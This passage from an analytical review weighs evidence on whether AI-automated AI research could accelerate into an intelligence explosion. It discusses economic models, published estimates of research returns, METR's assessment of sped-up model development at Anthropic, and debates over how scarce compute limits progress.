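- They find that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same.
- They leave the gain in research effort per ECI point open, and solve for the value at which the loop reaches a strength of 1.

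That value is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make the company's research 15% more productive.

The recent average seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

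Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes people's own work, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and experiments do not increase, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

They nevertheless expect the figure to rise, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average can also hide a recent increase. If AI had made researchers 1.3 times as productive after the first ten of the 16 points, and four times as productive by the end, each of the last six points would have added about 20%, which is above the threshold, although the average was still 9%.

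The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Pretraining efficiency has tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold annual growth across all stages of training combined. At that rate, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But AI companies have also greatly increased the compute they use for coding agents. If research inputs have more than tripled each year as a result, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. The calibration helps identify what to measure, but it does not establish which side of the threshold the industry was on.

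Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the loop from spending. A more capable model is equivalent to more copies of the old one, and older research implies that each ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. If a company minimises its costs, the gain in research effort from each point is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the loop to reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half at the upper estimate and close to 100% at the lower one.

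This method also shows how experiments could stop the acceleration after full automation. If experiments accounted for two-thirds of research spending and AI researchers for the rest, the loop's strength would be only 0.3 to 0.65. The calculation leaves out the additional experiments that better algorithms allow, which could raise the loop's strength above 1.

### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

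Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a single quantity. In the task model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the automated share of tasks to improve fast enough:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here a 1% advance in AI technology raises the research output of each unit of inference compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The factor 1 − σ appears because a shrinking human share matters more when abundant AI work can partly make up for scarce human work.

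The lower of the two returns eventually determines the pace of progress. A high return in one cannot make up for a low return in the other, because the company would run short of either AI workers or tasks they can do.

The paper estimates r_E and r_C from growth rates. Research staff at leading companies have multiplied by about 2.4 a year, and efficiency by about 2.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives an r_E of 1.07. For r_C, the paper uses the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and attributes 46% of it to software, which gives a central value of 3.45.

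The paper then draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. The median r_E stays at 1.07, while the median r_C falls to 2.01. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. In another 37% only efficiency falls short, in 7% only automation does, and in the remaining 7% both do. The paper stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

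Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of rates meet both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. The central rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Only the highest estimate measures the cost of running models, which is what the condition concerns, and using it alone would give an r_E of 1.36. But if growth in experimental compute counts as a research input, the denominator rises from 0.86 to 1.15, and r_E falls to 0.80 at the central rate. Both choices are defensible, and they put r_E on opposite sides of the threshold. Because the model otherwise leaves out experiments, a company could also meet both conditions and still be unable to run enough of them.

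### Published estimates of r

Other estimates of r cluster around the threshold too. The table includes one for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), and figures from work introduced in earlier sections.

| Source | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Cost of running and training AI models |
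| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |

These values come from different kinds of software, and only some researchers adjust them for conditions in a future AI company, so they are not independent measurements of one number.

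Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r depends heavily on their adjustments. They start with 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets developers train more capable models. Improvements after pretraining raise it to 4. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns worsen as the field matures. The doubling is based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other adjustments would leave r well below 1.

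### Weak links and a slow start

Even if r is high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, the years before it may look uneventful. *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) examines the role of weak links in the whole economy. A weak link is an essential task that holds back output however well machines do the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies almost the same mechanics to AI research.

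A simple example shows how weak links can produce a slow start. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of all research tasks each year, AI labour is unlimited, and σ between tasks is 0.5. The third column of the table gives cognitive labour as a multiple of what people could supply alone. The last column gives the resulting research effort with the number of experiments fixed and, as in the earlier example, equal weights on experiments and labour and a ρ of −0.2.

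| Year | Automated share | Cognitive labour | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 70% | 11 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 | 6.0 |

Cognitive labour takes three years to double, then grows ninefold between years seven and nine. Automation proceeds at the same rate throughout, but growth accelerates because each further tenth of the tasks automated is a larger share of those humans still do. An observer in year five who extrapolated from the speed-up so far would badly underestimate growth over the next four years.

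Scarce experiments make the later rise in research effort much less steep. It only doubles in the last two years, and at 99% automation it would reach 15 times its starting level, compared with 10,000 times for cognitive labour. The compute bottleneck therefore limits the size of an acceleration that the human bottleneck has already delayed.

The length of the slow phase depends on how fast tasks are automated, and weak links don't determine that speed. At the rate inferred from METR's tasks, AI would go from doing half of the research work to doing nine-tenths of it in about eight months, rather than the four years in this example. The slow phase could therefore be short in AI research even if it is long in the whole economy, where many tasks are physical.

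### Simulations that begin with a jump

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations of what follows full automation, by contrast, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It then accelerates as long as r exceeds 1. They assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero when software can improve no further.

At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the jump accounts for most of the speed-up. By their measure, which includes gains in capability, software had been doubling every three months, and after the jump it doubles every 11 days. With r starting at 1.2, their equations imply that the pace rises only about 16% further. It peaks within three months, after about eight doublings, and then declines. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. Since they credit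 software with half of recent AI progress, they would count this as a little over three years of overall AI progress.

Across all of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one is nearly 60%, and the chance of fitting at least ten is about 20%. The more extreme outcomes need a high r and a distant limit on software, so that acceleration can continue after the jump. Davidson and Houlden put this limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates research. To estimate it, they compared AI training with human learning, then guessed how far human learning falls short of the limit. They call it a massive uncertainty and note that the gains would be much larger than any observed so far.

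In a second version, the boost from AI starts at 10% and grows to its full size over five years. Progress starts slowly, unlike in the main simulations, but the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to other changes in this version, which starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Even so, the result shows that a slow start is not good evidence that the acceleration will be mild.

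The weak-links example mostly covers the approach to full automation, while the main simulations start when AI has taken over the last tasks. The two conflict only if some tasks stay with people indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden assume that none do, and that enough thinking can always compensate for scarce experiments. If either assumption is wrong, the jump would be smaller or spread over a longer period.

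### How an early spurt could fade

Acceleration can also start early and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues show how a temporary growth spurt can occur when AI improves some parts of model training more than others.

Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI helps improve only one of them. A tenfold gain in that process cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A further 1% gain in it would cut the total by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% at the start. The feedback loop is now less than a fifth as strong, even though AI is as good at the work as before. Unless AI begins to improve the second process too, overall efficiency can at most double.

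Some algorithms also have limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip runs at half the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. A spurt of progress could therefore use up the gains that are easiest to check and leave the harder ones as the new bottleneck.

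Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a related process in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). They compare improvements to apples hanging at different heights, and AI can reach only those below a certain height. Abundant agents soon pick every apple within reach, and progress then stalls until a more capable model can reach higher. Over longer periods, progress would depend on how quickly AI's reach extends and how many apples hang at each height.

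METR's NanoGPT results fit this description, and Cunningham and colleagues take them as a sign that one additional feedback path is weak. Along that path, better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to run, so a company can use more of them. This path could push the whole loop past the threshold even if the main path fell short, but not if additional researchers soon run out of improvements to find. Later models have made larger gains on a similar contest, which the apple-picking model would also predict. The data do not yet show whether each new model opens up more improvements than the last.

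Progress might also accelerate only in the abilities AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster at tasks with a clear score while AI made ordinary progress in fields where data is scarce and success is hard to measure. An AI company could therefore be well past the threshold while most users noticed little change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reviews of the economics of AI, including Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), largely set aside the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

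Finally, some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each new algorithm is useful only with more training compute than the last one needed. Capability then stops rising if the stock of chips is fixed, even if researchers keep discovering better algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because their computing power was growing, and might find different ones if it stopped growing.

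### The debate over a fast takeoff

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues against a fast takeoff, a rapid surge from AI that helps with research to superintelligence. Lambert accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but expects losses in every cycle of self-improvement. More agents and compute lead to more repetition, and AI systems become harder to improve as they become more complex. Lambert therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

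The models already include the first two of these losses. Repetition lowers λ and harder problems raise β, so both reduce r, but they prevent acceleration only if they bring the strength of the loop below 1. To support the argument about complexity, Lambert quotes a passage on the views of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, according to which patents per person peaked in the late nineteenth century. This is weak evidence about AI research, because patent counts don't measure the patents' value and the inventors were human.

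The prediction of linear progress also depends on the scale. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the ECI rises steadily by about 15 points a year. Linear progress on the ECI can therefore reflect very fast exponential growth in the underlying technology, but not a rising growth rate.

Lambert's argument about narrow research is harder to answer. Agents can lower a single error score, but a better score does not always make a model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training to the last 1% to 3% of performance. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in a similar way, engineering competently but making poor decisions about what to investigate.

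Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to conclude that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of 15% with 9% implies a much smaller gap, but their model can also produce Naam's. For example, if running AI researchers takes 10% of research spending, the spending method gives a gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, which is 5 to 10 times too low.

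Naam's figure is therefore plausible for the present loop. It is weaker evidence about the future, because by the same method the loop would be five times as strong if that share of spending rose from 10% to 50%. Companies could make that change quickly if AI researchers became good enough to justify it. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

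The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, calls the case cogent but dependent on many assumptions. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, also doubts that the debate should centre on this question. He thinks AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

In contrast to the sceptics, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects faster progress than he did earlier in 2026, when he thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind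 largely because he saw AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers.

Mathematics is an example of how quickly AI can go from assisting experts to solving problems they could not. This counts against any claim that AI cannot produce original work. But a proof needs no training run and a proof checker can easily confirm it, so mathematics has neither the compute bottleneck nor the problem of recognising good work that Lambert describes. It is the best guide to the parts of AI research that have a reliable score and can use small experiments.

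In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel addresses a reader's complaint that AI performs far worse in everyday work than such forecasts suggest. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A model that learns poorly on the job could still speed up research enough to help produce one that learns well, but only if the research does not require the missing ability.

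Forecasters who disagree about the mechanism are closer on the probabilities than their arguments suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and in the Epoch AI essay he co-wrote, he expected a shortage of compute to end a software-driven acceleration early. A 20% chance within about two years leaves substantial room for that expectation to be wrong, or for an explosion that does not rely on software alone.

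## What has been observed inside AI companies

Most evidence on the feedback loop comes from economic models, tests of single research tasks and surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast one company's models were improving. The outside evaluators had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

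### How fast Anthropic's models improved

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or 3x.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) estimates the new trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. If one AECI point equals one point on Epoch's index, growth in effective compute has gone from about tenfold a year to more than eightyfold.

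The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. That could mean that the main analysis understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the published scores alone don't establish a doubling.

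METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who saw the redacted material, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

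*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed scarce experiments against scarce human judgement or long training runs. A year is also a short horizon, and a ceiling at several times the old pace might not be obvious to people working at twice the old pace.

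### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

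The first account shows how AI can speed up research before it can do it alone. METR found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the areas of training that matter most, but researchers saw "signs of life".

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a reply to the METR findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has thus doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could have come from the same change in training method a year later.

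If that explanation is right, the faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data about the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The explanation is consistent with steady growth in total training compute, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster.

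Model size is another possible explanation for the faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's scores may have jumped because it belongs to a larger and more compute-intensive class of models. If so, progress could slow again as compute returns to its trend. METR's data on newer, unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump alone, since scores kept rising quickly afterwards. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. In that case, AI sped up progress by about half for much of 2026, and the doubling is more recent.

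These explanations can all be partly true. METR's 80% refers only to the acceleration as of October. The case for a large AI contribution is stronger for late 2026 than for the year as a whole, but most of the evidence that would show how much stronger is redacted.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the supply of cognitive labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

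The inference has three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose they used to supply a share s of the growth in effective compute. Doubling the total then takes algorithmic progress that is 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is one-half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
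2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula, R = E^0.5·N^0.5. If experiments stay on their old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at a labour uplift of perhaps 10, and calls the figure very uncertain.

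The second step depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments, and on how easily one can replace the other. The table gives the labour uplift needed before any ideas run out.

| Assumption | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only input | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
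| Labour has a weight of one-third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a weight of 0.55 for labour, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate from research spending implies about one-third. That difference alone changes the answer by a factor of two to four. In the last row, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort. If AI labour did double overall progress while experiments stayed on trend, the scarcity of experiments cannot limit research as severely as it does in that row.

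The third step could matter more than Cotra allows. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the returns to research are 1 and efficiency used to triple each year. With those values and equal weights, doubling the old pace of algorithmic progress would require 4 times as much labour at first and 12 times as much after six months. At 2.5 times the old pace, the requirement would rise from 6.3 times to 32 times over the same period. Higher returns would reduce these figures, as would better algorithms that let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

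The result also depends on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the first two steps give a labour uplift of about 2.

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times faster, not that the company has ten times the staff. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

### What employees and companies report

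Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times on average. Cotra notes that this closely matches an uplift of 10. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence because people answered with emoji reactions and little deliberation. The match is also less impressive if the uplift actually required could be anywhere from 2 to 30.

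Earlier surveys produced lower figures, including the median fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. According to the essay, an uplift that large is very unlikely.

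Self-reports on AI have misled researchers before. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that gap and would not apply to Anthropic's staff. METR also found problems in an Anthropic staff survey from February 2026, including a small sample, coarse answer options and a missing response that the company had counted as a negative one.

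METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code people produce. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

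The estimated gain in total output barely changes with the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work. Output rises by a factor of 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 3.07 if σ is 3. In the first case, people shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster to produce an eightfold increase in code. In the second, people spend nearly all their time coding and need to be only 4.2 times faster at it. If coding and other work were perfect complements, the volume of code could at most have doubled. The eightfold increase therefore shows that the bottleneck is not absolute, at least among the tasks of a single researcher.

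The new code may not be worth as much as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for the middle of that range, and for AI helping most with unimportant code, brings the uplift down to about 2. People may also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

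An uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is well below METR's figure for October, but it describes the spring and leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

Anthropic's official estimates rose over the year. In April it described the acceleration as "well short" of a lasting doubling due to AI. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in that assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high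 than too low, and still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, reading the later assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

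OpenAI has published more about the inputs to research than about its pace. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, a doubling about every 27 days. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds a similar growth rate for researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's graph that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August.

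This growth has to slow soon. Even if coding agents started with only 1% of a company's research compute, about six more months of growth at the July rate would have them using all of it, leaving none for experiments. Much of the increase also probably started from a very low level, so it is weak evidence of how much additional research OpenAI gets from its agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. It also warns that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In Anthropic's tests of single tasks, performance has also risen far more than the overall pace of progress.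 The company asks each new model to make training code run faster, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

### Earlier forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about an acceleration of AI R&D in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The study started from the prospect that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade, and from economic models in which automated research then compresses years of progress into months. About fifteen months later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at one company had doubled, although agents still could not make major contributions to model training on their own. If AI is the main cause, a considerable speed-up came well before agents had the ability that the study associated with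 a much larger speed-up. METR had raised this possibility in its review of Anthropic's February report, criticising the report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

Individual forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions of a slow start. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because automating code could produce an early gain just before scarcer inputs start to limit progress.

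### Telling a ceiling from continued acceleration

Research whose pace has doubled could be approaching its ceiling or could keep accelerating. The table starts from a doubling of overall progress and shows what would happen if labour then grew by a further 10 or 100 times, before any ideas ran out. It assumes that labour and experiments have equal weights, algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, and experiments stay on their old trend.

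| σ | Labour uplift that doubles overall progress | Pace with 10 times more labour | Pace with 100 times more labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 11 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.83 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 17 |

Nobody can measure the present uplift precisely enough to tell 6 from 11, so σ cannot be inferred from the doubling. The cases would be easy to distinguish after another hundredfold increase in labour.

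A doubling in the pace of overall progress would also leave the strength of the feedback loop uncertain. A loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, which is enough to double overall progress under these assumptions. Growth would then settle at that rate. A loop whose strength is still rising and will pass the threshold of 1 could produce the same speed for a while.

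Even if the faster pace never increased further, its duration would be evidence about the ceiling on research effort. If returns to research are 1 and efficiency used to triple each year, sustaining algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace requires research effort to grow about fivefold a year beyond its previous trend. A ceiling of 5.7 times the original effort (a σ of 0.71) would end the faster pace after about six months, and a ceiling of 32 times would end it after about 19 months. If returns are 2, these periods double. If AI sustained a doubled pace through 2027, that would be strong evidence against a low, fixed ceiling, though the pace could have lasted because better algorithms made more experiments possible.

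If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new slope, and then perhaps slow down. If AI is driving the acceleration, the slope should steepen again as Anthropic deploys better models internally, and OpenAI's trend should show a second break that no new training method explains. This test works only if the size of AI's contribution is clear. It also requires benchmarks that can still distinguish the best models, because saturated benchmarks could make an acceleration look like a plateau.

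Companies' use of chips would also help show whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck. If they are, researchers would spend more time waiting for chips, and a company would stop moving compute from experiments to agents even as the agents improved. If the agents' share of research compute keeps growing and progress speeds up with it, additional thinking must still be worth more than the experiments it displaces. OpenAI published a second report in November that covers agent use relative to the cost of human labour, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index. Publishing such figures regularly, along with the split of research compute between agents and experiments, would let outsiders follow this comparison between thinking and experiments.

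## How reorganised research could get around the bottleneck

AI companies developed their research methods while expert labour was expensive and computing power kept getting cheaper. A researcher who doesn't know which of twenty settings works best will often try all twenty, because a week of analysis would cost more than the chip time. If AI makes the analysis cheap and the stock of chips stops growing, researchers have a reason to redesign their work to use more analysis and fewer experiments. A shortage of experiments could therefore hold research back severely at first but much less after the redesign.

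### Short-run and long-run substitution

Suppose a bakery's two ovens can bake 60 large loaves an hour. Hiring more bakers this week will not increase that number. But the same dough bakes in half the time if the bakers shape it into rolls. Rolls take three times as much work, so they weren't worth making while bakers were expensive. Once bakers are cheap, switching to rolls doubles the amount of bread the two ovens can produce.

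Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. Paul Samuelson set it out in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) and named it after a French chemist who had studied how chemical systems adjust to a disturbance. When an input's price changes, a buyer responds at least as strongly if everything else can adjust as if something else is fixed. The bakery owner can always keep the old recipe, so more time to adjust can only add options. The principle does not determine how large the long-run response will be or how long it will take. The response can also reach a limit, since bread takes time to bake under any recipe.

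Forethought uses the same reasoning against the manufacturing estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ). Most such estimates measure how output responds within about a year, and those that cover longer periods tend to be higher. Forethought cites the economist Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that when labour floods in, workers soon run short of equipment, but people then invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs.

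Suppose every research method needs thinking and compute in fixed proportions, and a method that uses half the compute per result needs twice the thinking. With 100 times as much thinking and the same chips, the old method produces nothing extra, but a method that uses a tenth of the compute and ten times the thinking per result produces ten times as many results. Free choice among the methods raises σ from 0, its value for each method alone, to 1. But if every available method needs at least a third of the original compute per result, output can only triple.

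Forethought also notes that a σ of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. But a σ below 1 fits much of the same history if technology kept making the scarcer input more productive, so this support is weaker than it seems. In AI research the scarcer input would be experimental compute, so whether σ is 1 or lower, the outcome depends on how many more results better methods can get from each chip.

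The compute savings would not have to be large at first. Under the manufacturing estimate, with equal weights on labour and experiments, when labour has grown a hundredfold, research would go as fast as it would with a σ of 1 if its methods needed a third of the compute per experiment. That fraction would have to fall to about an eighth when labour has grown a thousandfold, and to about 1/190 when it has grown a millionfold.

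### Smaller experiments

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as compute grows. If a team can trust the formula across a thousandfold range of compute, it can test an idea with a thousandth of the compute that a full-sized run needs.

Many important methods came from small experiments. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 operations, and each model trained on a single machine with eight chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both openly published. About half of these innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips.

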